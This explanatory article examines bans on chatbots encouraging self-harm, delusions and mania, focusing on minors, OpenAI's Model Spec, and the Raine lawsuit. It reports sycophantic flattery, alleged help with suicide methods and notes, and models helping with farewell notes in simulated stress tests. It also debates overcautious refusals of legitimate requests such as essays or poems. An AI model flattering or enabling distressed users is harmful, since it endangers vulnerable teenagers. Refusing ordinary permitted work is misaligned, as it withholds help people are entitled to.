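# Bans on encouraging self-harm, delusions and mania in chatbots used by minors

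## Why chatbots needed these rules

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. OpenAI and some of its competitors forbid their chatbots to encourage self-harm, delusions or mania in users. Self-harm here means deliberately injuring oneself, with or without the wish to die, and includes suicide. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite strong evidence against it and that their culture or religion does not explain. Mania is a sustained state of abnormally high energy and elevated or irritable mood, with signs such as little need for sleep, grandiosity and rash decisions. OpenAI's bans cover users of every age. Since December 2025 the company has added stricter rules for users under 18, and in August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

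A company that wants its chatbot to follow such a rule cannot check the replies in advance, because the chatbot generates them during the conversation.

### How a chatbot comes to behave as it does

Every chatbot of this kind uses a language model, a very large network of adjustable numbers. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of writing from books, websites and forums. At each point in the text, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. After a vast number of corrections, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. To produce a reply, software picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete.

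At this stage the model has no particular leaning towards safe or helpful answers. It can continue good advice from a crisis counsellor or a forum thread where people encourage each other to hurt themselves, since the internet contains both.

Chatbots get this leaning from training on human preferences. The developer has the model write two answers to the same message, and people pick the one they prefer. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. The gap between two scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other. The developer then has the chatbot write new answers, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also have AI models judge answers against written standards.

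OpenAI publishes its standards in a document named the Model Spec. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes the rules in it as "our intended model behavior". The behavior is intended rather than guaranteed because training makes a forbidden reply less likely but does not add a hard-coded check that every reply must pass.

After release, the developer steers the model with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software puts before the conversation and normally hides from the user. It might give the date, set a tone or identify the account as a teenager's. These instructions work only because training has made the model likely to follow text in that position. Each time the user sends a message, the model receives the system prompt and the conversation so far. After hours of chat, a few paragraphs from the company precede a very long record of the user's own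 words.

Safety classifiers are separate programs that run alongside the model and score messages for signs of a given risk, such as suicidal intent. When a score passes a threshold the company has set, the service can block the reply, switch to a more cautious model, display a helpline or send the exchange to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold catches more people in danger but also interrupts more people who are not, such as students writing essays on *Romeo and Juliet*.

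According to the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, a product review by the Youth AI Safety Institute, the research arm of the American children's media charity Common Sense Media, ChatGPT for Teens is a set of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate model. ChatGPT switches them on for accounts that it treats as belonging to 13- to 17-year-olds.

### Sycophancy

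Preference training is known to make chatbots sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a reward model fitted to their choices will score agreement highly, and the chatbot learns to produce it.

In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, within days of release because the new version excessively praised almost anything users wrote. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery.

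A sycophantic chatbot makes a cover letter worse, but it can endanger a user in distress. If a 16-year-old writes that his family would not miss him, a reply that mirrors this in warm language confirms his belief. Agreement is also dangerous when a girl explains that her teachers are sending her coded messages, or when a boy on his third night without sleep wants help putting all his savings into a company he thought of that evening. Yet these users may well rate the agreeable reply highly. A friend would eventually disagree or need to sleep, but a chatbot is available at four in the morning and can keep agreeing for hundreds of messages.

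### How many minors use chatbots, and for what

According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, 67% of American 9- to 17-year-olds have used a chatbot. The figure comes from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children in March 2026. Use rises with age, from 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds to 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds. The 9- to 12-year-olds are younger than the 13- to 17-year-olds OpenAI had in mind when it wrote its rules for minors.

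An earlier survey produced a similar total. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, report that 64% of 13- to 17-year-olds used chatbots in autumn 2025, about three in ten of them daily. Only about half of the parents in the same survey thought that their teenager did. (The researchers work at the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, and questioned 1,458 teenagers along with their parents.)

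Most of this use is for schoolwork, looking things up or fun. Estimates of how many young people bring their troubles to a chatbot vary a good deal with the question:

- McClain and colleagues found that 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice.
- McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a survey published in the journal *JAMA Pediatrics*, found that 19.2% of 12- to 21-year-olds had sought mental health advice from one. That comes to about 8.2 million people.
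- Common Sense Media found that 37% of the 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, which is a little under a third of all children that age.

The three figures are compatible. Discussing a personal problem can mean talking about a quarrel with a friend, so the last question counts far more people than the other two. The 19.2% includes young adults, and McBain and colleagues found that the odds of using chatbots this way were several times as high for people aged 18 to 21 as for those aged 12 to 14. The 12% is probably the closest estimate of the share of minors who go to a chatbot for support, and it amounts to about two and a half million American teenagers. That figure dates from autumn 2025, and use has been growing. The research organisation RAND, where several of the *JAMA Pediatrics* researchers work, had put the share at 13.1% in a similar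 survey a year before the one that found 19.2%, according to its *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026).

McBain and colleagues also found that 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one, so no one else would often know about a bad reply. Of the same group, 91.7% rated the advice as somewhat or very helpful, but RAND cautions that the ratings may reflect the chatbots' flattery more than the quality of the advice.

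Children who use AI more also tend to be lonelier. In the Common Sense Media survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. The survey cannot show whether chatbots make children lonelier or lonely children seek out chatbots. Either way, a large share of the children with the fewest people to contradict a chatbot are among its heaviest users.

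### Adam Raine and the lawsuits

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. On 26 August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their lawyers include the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group. Its press release, *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), summarizes their claim that ChatGPT "validated, encouraged and assisted" Adam in planning his death.

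Adam's parents allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. They say the chatbot at first encouraged him to think positively, but from January 2025 gave him information about methods, and later discouraged him from confiding in his mother and helped with a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing. According to the complaint, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

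In October 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine amended their lawsuit to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) also includes claims of negligence and of strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The complaint cites the Model Spec as well. According to Particle.news' *Family’s Amended Suit Says OpenAI Weakened ChatGPT Self-Harm Rules Before Teen’s Death*, the parents object to a May 2024 instruction that the assistant should not quit a conversation about suicidal thoughts. They argue that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. There is still a case for the instruction, because a chatbot that breaks off when a teenager mentions suicide may leave him with nobody to talk to.

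OpenAI denied responsibility in court on 25 November 2025, saying that a full reading of the chats shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he first used it. It added in a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), that the complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context". OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and reported in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

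Both sides agree that the chatbot recommended help many times. They disagree about what else it wrote and whether that contributed to his death. A chat history can contain more than a hundred crisis referrals (replies that direct the user to a helpline, a clinician or a trusted adult) and also a reply that encourages suicide. A ban on encouragement applies to that reply regardless of the number of referrals.

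The rulings so far concern procedure, and no judge or jury has tested either account. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy placed the Raine case in a coordinated proceeding with 11 others so that one judge could manage them all. OpenAI had supported this and the Raines had opposed it, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Murphy also paused all 12 cases until a coordination judge took over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Tech Justice Law Project expects four more private suits, filed on 14 October 2026, to join the proceeding, and that eight state attorneys general brought their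 own cases the same day.

Character.AI, whose app lets users talk to invented characters, faced such a claim before OpenAI did. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the death of her son Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14 after becoming attached to one of the characters. Other families later sued too. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others, so no court has decided whether the chatbot caused her son's death.

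### The order in which the rules arrived

OpenAI already had a rule against encouraging self-harm when Adam Raine died, so if his parents' account is correct, ChatGPT broke it. This is why people describe the later measures for teenagers as "reinforcing existing bans". When OpenAI published its Under-18 Principles, the part of the Model Spec on users aged 13 to 17, it said the rest of the document still applied to both adults and teenagers. The principles set out how to apply it to teenagers.

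- **May 2024:** OpenAI publishes the first Model Spec, with guidance on users who express suicidal thoughts.
- **February 2025:** A revised Model Spec places the rule against encouraging self-harm among "risky situations" that require extra care.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI extends the self-harm rule to delusions and mania. In the same month it estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which at the service's size means hundreds of thousands of people.
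- **18 December 2025:** OpenAI adds the Under-18 Principles.
- **18 August 2026:** OpenAI announces ChatGPT for Teens.

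## What the written rules forbid

The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out its rule against encouraging self-harm, delusions and mania in six sentences of instructions and five sample conversations. The heading is labelled "Root", which means that no app developer or user can override the rule.

### The rule clause by clause

The section begins, "The assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm." OpenAI does not define either verb. In ordinary use, encouraging self-harm means approving of it, urging it or making it sound reasonable, and enabling it means giving practical help. A chatbot that gives a plain factual answer to a suicidal user's question about methods therefore breaks the rule by enabling self-harm, even if it doesn't encourage it. In one of the sample conversations, even a shopping tip counts as a violation because the user had hinted at suicide.

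OpenAI asks for more than a refusal. The model should also convey that the user is not alone and that people and resources can help. If the user is in imminent danger, it should always advise seeking help immediately.

The model should respond in the same way when "context strongly suggests a credible risk", even if the user never mentions suicide. The indirect signs OpenAI names are veiled statements, such as a remark that everyone would be better off without the user, and ambiguous messages that come with worrying details about the user's distress or access to something dangerous. This reverses OpenAI's usual advice on ambiguity, which is that the model should normally assume good intentions and help when a user might be planning something illegal but the intent is unclear. The words "strongly" and "credible" are presumably there to limit false alarms, since teenagers often joke about dying,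 but careful readers could disagree about which messages qualify.

The model should also affirm what the user feels without "affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief" that might cause distress. If a girl thinks her teachers are sending her coded messages, the model can say that this sounds frightening, but it should not agree that they are doing it. An ungrounded belief is any belief without support in evidence, which includes more than delusions, so the model does not have to decide whether the girl is ill. (Elsewhere OpenAI tells it not to give diagnoses.) The rule covers only beliefs that might cause distress, so it does not apply to harmless ones, such as a casual interest in horoscopes. But the model has to predict which beliefs might cause distress, and a belief that delights someone today may terrify them next week. This section of the Spec makes no exception for beliefs that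 a person's culture or religion explains.

Under the last sentence, the model should try to recognize possible signs of delusions or mania and respond "safely and empathetically". This wording is much vaguer than the sentence on self-harm. "Must not" and "enable" apply only to self-harm, although the heading covers all three harms. The sample conversations make the rule somewhat clearer. In one, practical help with a sleepless user's impulsive plan counts as a violation. The whole section is at root level, so the softer verbs do not lower the rule's authority.

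### How the rule binds developers and users

Many chatbots that teenagers use come from companies that rent OpenAI's models. Such a company, which OpenAI calls a developer, writes its own instructions for the model and may want a chatbot that agrees with everything. OpenAI settles conflicts through a "chain of command" with five levels of authority:

1. **Root:** fixed rules, which can come only from the Model Spec and its detailed policies.
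2. **System:** rules that OpenAI can vary by product or by characteristics of the user, such as age.
3. **Developer:** instructions from the company that built the app.
4. **User:** requests from the person in the conversation.
5. **Guideline:** defaults that context alone can override.

Before replying, the model should gather all the instructions that might apply, drop any that conflict with a higher-level instruction or that a later message at the same level has replaced, and follow the rest.

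Suppose a developer tells the model to play a cheerful companion who always agrees with the user, and a 15-year-old writes that his classmates are actors hired to watch him. The instruction to agree now conflicts with a root rule, so the model should drop it. The instruction to be cheerful may still partly apply, as long as the reply takes his fear seriously. The boy cannot waive the rule, even if he insists or argues that it does not apply to him. OpenAI also tells the model not to let lower-level text, including its own earlier messages, influence how it interprets higher-level rules. A chatbot that agreed with the boy earlier in a long conversation should therefore not treat that as a reason to agree again.

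The related section on supporting users in mental health discussions is easier to override because it has only user-level authority. For example, a user could tell the model to stop bringing up helplines, and it could comply until there were signs of real danger. Under this section, the model should acknowledge feelings, avoid unrealistic reassurance and never change the subject or quit the conversation. Adam Raine's parents object to the instruction not to quit, which OpenAI still had in the Spec as a default six months after his death.

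The chain of command binds developers only through the model's training. The model has to detect when an instruction conflicts with the rule, and the text does not ensure that it will. OpenAI's usage policies, which are terms for customers, apply separately.

### How the text has changed

The version of 12 February 2025, also titled OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), had a narrower rule, "Do not encourage self-harm", with two sentences and one sample conversation. Two months before Adam Raine died, it already banned encouraging or enabling self-harm in the same words as the later version, but it lacked the passages on indirect signs, ungrounded beliefs and mania. A chatbot that missed a veiled hint in the spring of 2025 would not have violated the explicit wording of this rule, although it might have fallen short of the general guidance on mental health.

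The rule also had slightly less authority in February, when it belonged to a level named "platform" that included OpenAI's own system messages. A later instruction could replace an earlier one at the same level, so a system message could in principle have displaced the rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in September 2025 the company renamed the level "root" and placed it above system messages. No one has shown that a system message ever displaced the self-harm rule, so the change may have made no practical difference.

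In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section named "Respect real-world ties" along with the new text on delusions and mania. It forbids the model from engaging in a relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for relationships with people. This covers harm that the self-harm rule does not describe, such as when a chatbot never mentions suicide but persuades a lonely user that nobody else understands her.

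OpenAI revised the Spec twice more in 2026. The August version clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises, which probably bears on delusions, and how it should relate to teenagers. On 29 October, OpenAI reorganized the whole document around five values, which are serving what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI's note on this revision, reprinted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions no change to the rule on self-harm, delusions and mania, but it is too brief to rule out a change of wording. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version also explains how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform how the model understands a user. That could help the model recognize indirect signs,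 because a message that looks harmless alone may look worrying after a month of despairing ones.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, with the chain of command essentially unchanged. He also found that OpenAI, in explaining what root rules are for, now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on privacy and compliance with the law. It also moved a rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root level to user level. Developers and users can't override a root rule, but OpenAI can remove a rule's root status whenever it revises the document.

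### What the Under-18 Principles add

The Under-18 Principles of December 2025 rest on four commitments:

- to put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals;
- to promote real-world support, by encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources;
- to treat teenagers like teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults;
- to be transparent, by setting clear expectations.

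The commitment to safety changes the most between adults and teenagers. OpenAI says it wants to maximize adults' freedom as far as is safe and feasible, and to avoid being paternalistic. With a 14-year-old, safety is supposed to take priority whenever it conflicts with freedom. The commitment to treat teenagers like teenagers limits this somewhat, since a chatbot that answered every sad message with a lecture would be condescending.

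OpenAI lists six areas in which the model should take extra care with teenagers:

- suicide and other self-harm
- roleplay that is romantic or sexual
- explicit or graphic material
- drugs and dangerous activities
- eating problems and body image
- requests to keep unsafe behavior secret

The company had already applied such safeguards to users who gave an age under 18 when they signed up, so the principles were partly existing practice. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

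The item on secrets addresses a common situation, in which a girl who has hurt herself, for example, asks for an excuse to give her mother. A model that writes one helps hide the injury from the person most likely to notice it. Under the principles, the model should refuse to help conceal harm and should encourage her to involve a parent, guardian, professional or other trusted adult. Because some teenagers are in danger from a parent, OpenAI's wording also matters in allowing the model to suggest a teacher or doctor instead, but the model has to infer from the conversation that home is unsafe.

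Delusions and mania are missing from the list, and OpenAI's release notes do not include them among the additions for teenagers either. A 16-year-old in a manic state is covered by the all-ages rule and the general preference for early intervention and adult help. The omission is strange because OpenAI had added both conditions to the main rule only two months earlier.

In August 2026, with ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI tightened the principles on how the model relates to young users. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, the company promised to reduce "friend"-like behavior. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that the teen version may not suggest that it is conscious or has personal feelings for the user. Claims of having a body raise a similar problem because they present the chatbot as someone who could be physically present. The all-ages rule already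 discourages such claims to some extent. One of its examples of a bad reply has the assistant wishing it could hold a lonely user.

First-person roleplay makes such claims harder to police. A chatbot playing a character can express affection or make threats in that character's voice, and a teenager may respond as though they were real. OpenAI lets adults use roleplay by default, within its content limits. Under the December principles, the model must refuse to engage teenagers in immersive roleplay that is sexualized or violent or involves self-harm. According to TechCrunch, these limits apply even when a teenager presents the request as fictional or educational.

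| Subject | Rule for everyone, October 2025 | Added for ages 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | No encouragement or practical help; a supportive reply to indirect signs | No immersive roleplay about it; earlier intervention; more involvement of trusted adults |
| Delusions and mania | No affirming of ungrounded beliefs that might cause distress; an attempt to recognize warning signs | Nothing specific in OpenAI's summaries |
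| Secrets | A sample reply discourages hiding an eating problem | No help with concealing unsafe behavior |
| Emotional closeness | No relationship that displaces other people; no unprompted flirting | No suggestion of personal feelings for the user, since August 2026 |
| Roleplay | Allowed by default | No immersive sexualized or violent roleplay |

Elgan argues that the teen version is an admission that OpenAI can switch off harmful behavior and chooses to leave it on for adults. That is fair for simulated affection, because an adult can be just as lonely as a teenager. But the most dangerous replies were already forbidden for adults, at least on paper. The teen rules mostly add limits on things OpenAI thinks an adult may reasonably choose, such as a romantic story, and many adults would resent losing them.

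The principles do not cover children under 13, whom OpenAI does not allow to use ChatGPT. If such a child opens an adult account anyway, only the all-ages rule is certain to apply.

### What other developers forbid

Other large developers also have rules on self-harm, but few mention delusions or mania. The comparison below covers their public policies at the start of 2026.

| Developer | Harms named in its public rules | Minimum age | Treatment of minors |
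|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Self-harm, delusions, mania | 13 | Stricter rules |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Self-harm, psychosis, mania | 18 | Excluded |
| Google (Gemini) | Self-harm | 13 in most countries; younger through an account that a parent manages | Stricter rules |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Self-harm | 13 | Stricter rules; no access to invented characters |
| Character.AI | Self-harm | 13, or 16 in the European Union | Excluded from open-ended chat since November 2025 |
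| xAI (Grok) | Harm to human life, including the user's own | 13, with a parent's permission until 18 | An optional children's mode |

A usage policy such as xAI's restricts what customers may do with the product, so a company can publish one without committing itself to how the chatbot answers. The Model Spec contains instructions for the model, as does the system prompt that Anthropic publishes for its Claude apps. Anthropic's reference to mania comes from that prompt, which instructs the model not to reinforce beliefs that seem to arise from mania or psychosis.

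Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long public document on the model's values and conduct, acknowledges that some minors will use Claude even though Anthropic tries to exclude them. It says Claude should adjust its replies when there are signs that the user is a child, but should not guess at age on weak evidence.

Meta and OpenAI made nearly opposite choices about how a chatbot should respond when a teenager brings up suicide. In August 2025 Meta said it was training its chatbot not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers, and to direct them to expert resources. OpenAI tells its model to continue the conversation. Meta's approach makes a catastrophic reply less likely and is easier to test. But a teenager who has told nobody else may take a change of subject as another rejection. OpenAI's approach could serve that teenager better if the model stays reliable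 throughout the conversation.

### Fixed prohibitions and judgment

Developers can write such a rule as a fixed prohibition, such as "never give instructions for self-harm", or as a principle that the model applies with judgment, such as "care about the user's wellbeing". OpenAI leans towards rules. Mowshowitz describes its Spec as a set of rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasizes character and virtue. He thinks the October 2026 revision may have widened the difference.

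The first argument for prohibitions is predictability. OpenAI argues in the Spec that broad goals cannot settle what to do when they conflict, and that a model reasoning only from high-level principles would be less predictable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that widely used AI needs a clear public framework for its behavior. An outsider can hold a company to "must not enable self-harm" more easily than to "act with care". Prohibitions should also be harder to argue away. A desperate user may spend hours arguing that his case is an exception, and a model that weighs every argument on its merits may eventually accept a bad one. This is a particular worry with a sycophantic model, which already tends to side with the user.

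Judgment is necessary because no list of rules can anticipate every conversation. A model that refused whenever the word "suicide" appeared would fail students writing essays on the subject and miss users who hint at suicide without using the word. Anthropic's constitution also describes a risk of training on narrow rules. A model trained to always recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when this doesn't help the person, may learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and this could affect its behavior elsewhere. Anthropic has not shown that referrals to helplines have had this effect.

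The two companies are closer in practice than this suggests. Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions for extreme cases, and most of OpenAI's six sentences call for judgment, since a model cannot apply "credible risk" or "ungrounded belief" mechanically. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. A mixture of fixed rules and judgment seems right for this subject. Mistakenly giving practical help with suicide can be fatal, so a fixed ban is worth the occasional needless refusal. Recognizing that someone is at risk or becoming manic would require interpretation even if the rules were stricter.

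Where the wording is open to interpretation, the meaning of the rules depends largely on the sample conversations. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 Spec have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases. None of the October 2025 examples on self-harm, delusions and mania identifies the user as a teenager, so they too offer little help with hard cases, such as a 14-year-old whose talk of secret powers might be a game, a story or the start of an illness.

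### Intentions and behavior

OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2025 version of the Spec that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it. The company said much the same about the October 2026 version and is exploring new training methods to close the gap, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

When the Under-18 Principles came out, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told TechCrunch he appreciated that the company had thought about how its models should behave, but that intentions are only words unless it measures what the models do. The Raine case supports his point, because the ban was already in force and the two sides still dispute how ChatGPT behaved.

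Despite Adler's objection, a written rule is useful because it gives testers a standard. Without one, a company could call almost any reply acceptable after the fact. The useful figure would be the violation rate, the share of relevant conversations in which the model breaks the rule. This rate is easier to measure for some clauses than for others. A tester can usually tell from a single reply whether the chatbot gave practical help with self-harm, but may need the whole conversation and a clinician's opinion to decide whether it missed an indirect sign or slowly escalated a belief.

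## What counts as encouraging self-harm

People use the word "encourage" for at least five ways a chatbot can fail a teenager who is thinking about self-harm. The chatbot can urge her to do it, or approve of the idea by agreeing that her reasons are good. It can enable self-harm by giving practical help, even in a neutral or kind tone. It can help her hide an injury or a plan. It can fail to respond to a sign of risk, for example by continuing the conversation as usual after a message that would alarm a friend.

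The October 2025 version of the Model Spec reaches some of these failures more clearly than others.

| Failure | Example | Position in the Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Urging | The chatbot tells a teenager to go ahead | Forbidden at root level |
| Approving | It agrees that hurting herself is a sensible way to cope | Forbidden at root level, on the ordinary meaning of "encourage" |
| Enabling | It answers a question about methods | Forbidden at root level |
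| Concealing | It writes an excuse for her to give her mother | Absent from the root-level rule; forbidden for ages 13 to 17 by the Under-18 Principles |
| Failing to respond | It treats a veiled goodbye as small talk | Root-level instruction to reply supportively when the context strongly suggests a credible risk |

Hiding an injury arguably enables the next one by keeping away people who might step in, but OpenAI did not write this into the root-level rule. The omission matters for users whom ChatGPT treats as adults, including teenagers who gave a false age. OpenAI put its instruction on indirect signs in the same section, although failing to respond to them is not encouragement in ordinary English. A tester who looks only for harmful statements will therefore miss part of what the section covers.

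According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, 14.7% of the teenagers in an American survey of 3,466 reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Younger adolescents reported this more often than older ones. Some may have meant that the chatbot urged them to do it, while others may have meant that it agreed with them too readily or only answered a question.

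Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It found that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). But most models were still too willing to help with farewell notes and stories about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Replies increasingly combined advice to seek support with the harmful material. A company that counted only explicit urging as encouragement could therefore report great progress while its chatbot still enabled self-harm.

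### Hard cases

The rule is hardest to apply when a message has both an innocent and a worrying explanation. On a strict reading, the chatbot should act on the worrying one, while a lenient reading allows it to help as long as the innocent one remains plausible.

In OpenAI's example, a user writes that he has lost his job and can't pay his rent, and asks where to buy a rope. The approved reply expresses concern for his safety, suggests a professional or a crisis helpline, and does not say where to buy rope. OpenAI marks another reply as a violation because it tells him which shops sell rope, even though it also begins with sympathy.

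A strict reader would have the chatbot withhold this information for the rest of the conversation, whatever the user writes next. A lenient reader would have it ask whether he is thinking of suicide, and help if he gives a believable explanation. He may well have one, since people who can't pay their rent often have to move and need to tie furniture to a van. OpenAI's example stops after one reply, so it doesn't settle which reading is right. Refusing protects him very little, because he can find a hardware shop without a chatbot. The approved reply is more useful for raising the subject of his safety.

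Chatbots often miss such hints. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that tested chatbots with similar messages, including one that paired a personal setback with a request for information about something dangerous. The chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time.

The readings differ more sharply when a 16-year-old wants help with a dark poem for her English class. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult with a story that depicts a suicide, but that OpenAI would train it not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, "even in a creative writing setting". Taken strictly, this means the chatbot should decline to help with the poem, and perhaps also to answer a question about Sylvia Plath.

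The Under-18 Principles, which OpenAI published three months later, support a more lenient reading. CDO Magazine's summary says they restrict romantic, sexual and violent roleplay, and a poem is not roleplay. Calling the poem homework would not lift a limit, but it is unclear whether any limit covers the poem. A lenient chatbot would help with imagery and rhythm, leave out methods of self-harm, and ask how the girl is if the poem seems to be about her. This seems the better approach when nothing else in the conversation is worrying. If she has already written that she wants to die, Transluce's results are a good reason for the chatbot to put the poem aside.

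A boy who asks what to do about a suicidal friend may really be asking about himself. A strict chatbot would treat him as the person at risk, give him a crisis referral and say little else. A lenient one would take the question at face value and explain how to ask the friend about suicide, why he should stay in touch and why he should tell an adult even if the friend objects. The lenient reply is safer than it looks, because this advice would do no harm if the friend did not exist. The strict reply could leave both the boy and his friend without help. The chatbot should still refuse questions about suicide methods, whether or not the friend is real.

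Another teenager reveals that she has been hurting herself and asks the chatbot not to tell anyone. The Under-18 Principles forbid the model to help her hide it, but they don't forbid listening to her. On either a strict or a lenient reading, the chatbot should not promise secrecy, and such a promise could be false because the service may alert her parents. On the strict reading, it should also press her to tell an adult at once. On the lenient reading, it should first ask what she fears would happen, then help her choose an adult and find the words.

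Telling teenagers that their parents may find out can discourage them from seeking help. Zuromski and colleagues list fear of parents finding out among the barriers that keep suicidal young people from seeking help. They also report that researchers have not adequately studied how a chatbot should encourage a teenager to confide in a parent, or how it could recognize that a parent is part of the danger.

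Disordered eating is hard to classify because it can look like healthy ambition. A 15-year-old runner might ask for a severe diet and call it discipline. OpenAI does not say whether this counts as self-harm. Its example of a user who wants to starve herself without anyone noticing appears in the less binding section on mental health. The approved reply rejects starvation but ends by offering "alternative ways to get to what you want", which a girl who hates her body could take as an offer to help her lose weight.

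A strict reader would treat any diet that is unsafe for a growing body as self-harm, so the chatbot should give the runner no targets and suggest she see a doctor. A lenient reader would allow ordinary sports nutrition until she showed a sign of illness, such as disgust at her body or secrecy about meals. The strict reading is easier to defend here, because chatbots are poor at spotting the signs the lenient one depends on. The company Mpathic tested whether models could detect disordered eating in conversations about dieting, fitness and health. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models did worse on this than on suicide and missed subtle but critical clues. In March 2026 OpenAI gave app developers a ready-made policy on "harmful body ideals and behaviors" for their own safety classifiers (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for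 teens*, 2026).

### How chatbots compare with clinicians

Researchers have tried to replace such arguments with measurements by comparing chatbots with clinicians. In a 2025 study led by RAND, clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide on a five-level scale of risk, from very low to very high. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times and recorded whether each of the 9,000 replies answered the question directly, as HealthDay (2025) reported.

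ChatGPT and Claude answered every question at the lowest risk level, such as requests for suicide statistics, and all three chatbots declined the questions at the highest level. Their responses to questions between these levels were inconsistent. For example, they sometimes answered a medium-risk request for guidance for someone with suicidal thoughts and sometimes did not (Euronews, 2025).

The study tested older models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), so it is now mainly of historical interest. It also measured whether a chatbot answered, but not whether it answered well. For someone worried about a friend, a direct answer may be the right one. The study also asked each question on its own, whereas a clinician would want to know what the person had said before.

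*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, found the same pattern, with chatbots doing well at the extremes of risk and poorly in the middle, but not in every study it covered. In one study of military veterans, ChatGPT and Gemini underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute. GPT-4o recommended a hospital stay for every veteran, regardless of risk.

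Another comparison used a standard test of how well people judge replies to a suicidal person. Test-takers rate possible replies, and their score is the distance between their ratings and those of suicide experts, so a lower score is better. According to a systematic review, *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, Claude scored 36.7, better than trained mental health professionals. ChatGPT scored 45.7, about the same as counsellors with a master's degree, and Gemini scored 54.5, close to untrained school staff.

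All three models rated replies as more appropriate than the experts did. Zuromski and colleagues report that the models consistently overrated replies that sounded warm or validating, even when experts thought them clinically wrong. This is what one would expect from sycophantic models, and it is a problem for developers who use AI models to judge a chatbot's answers.

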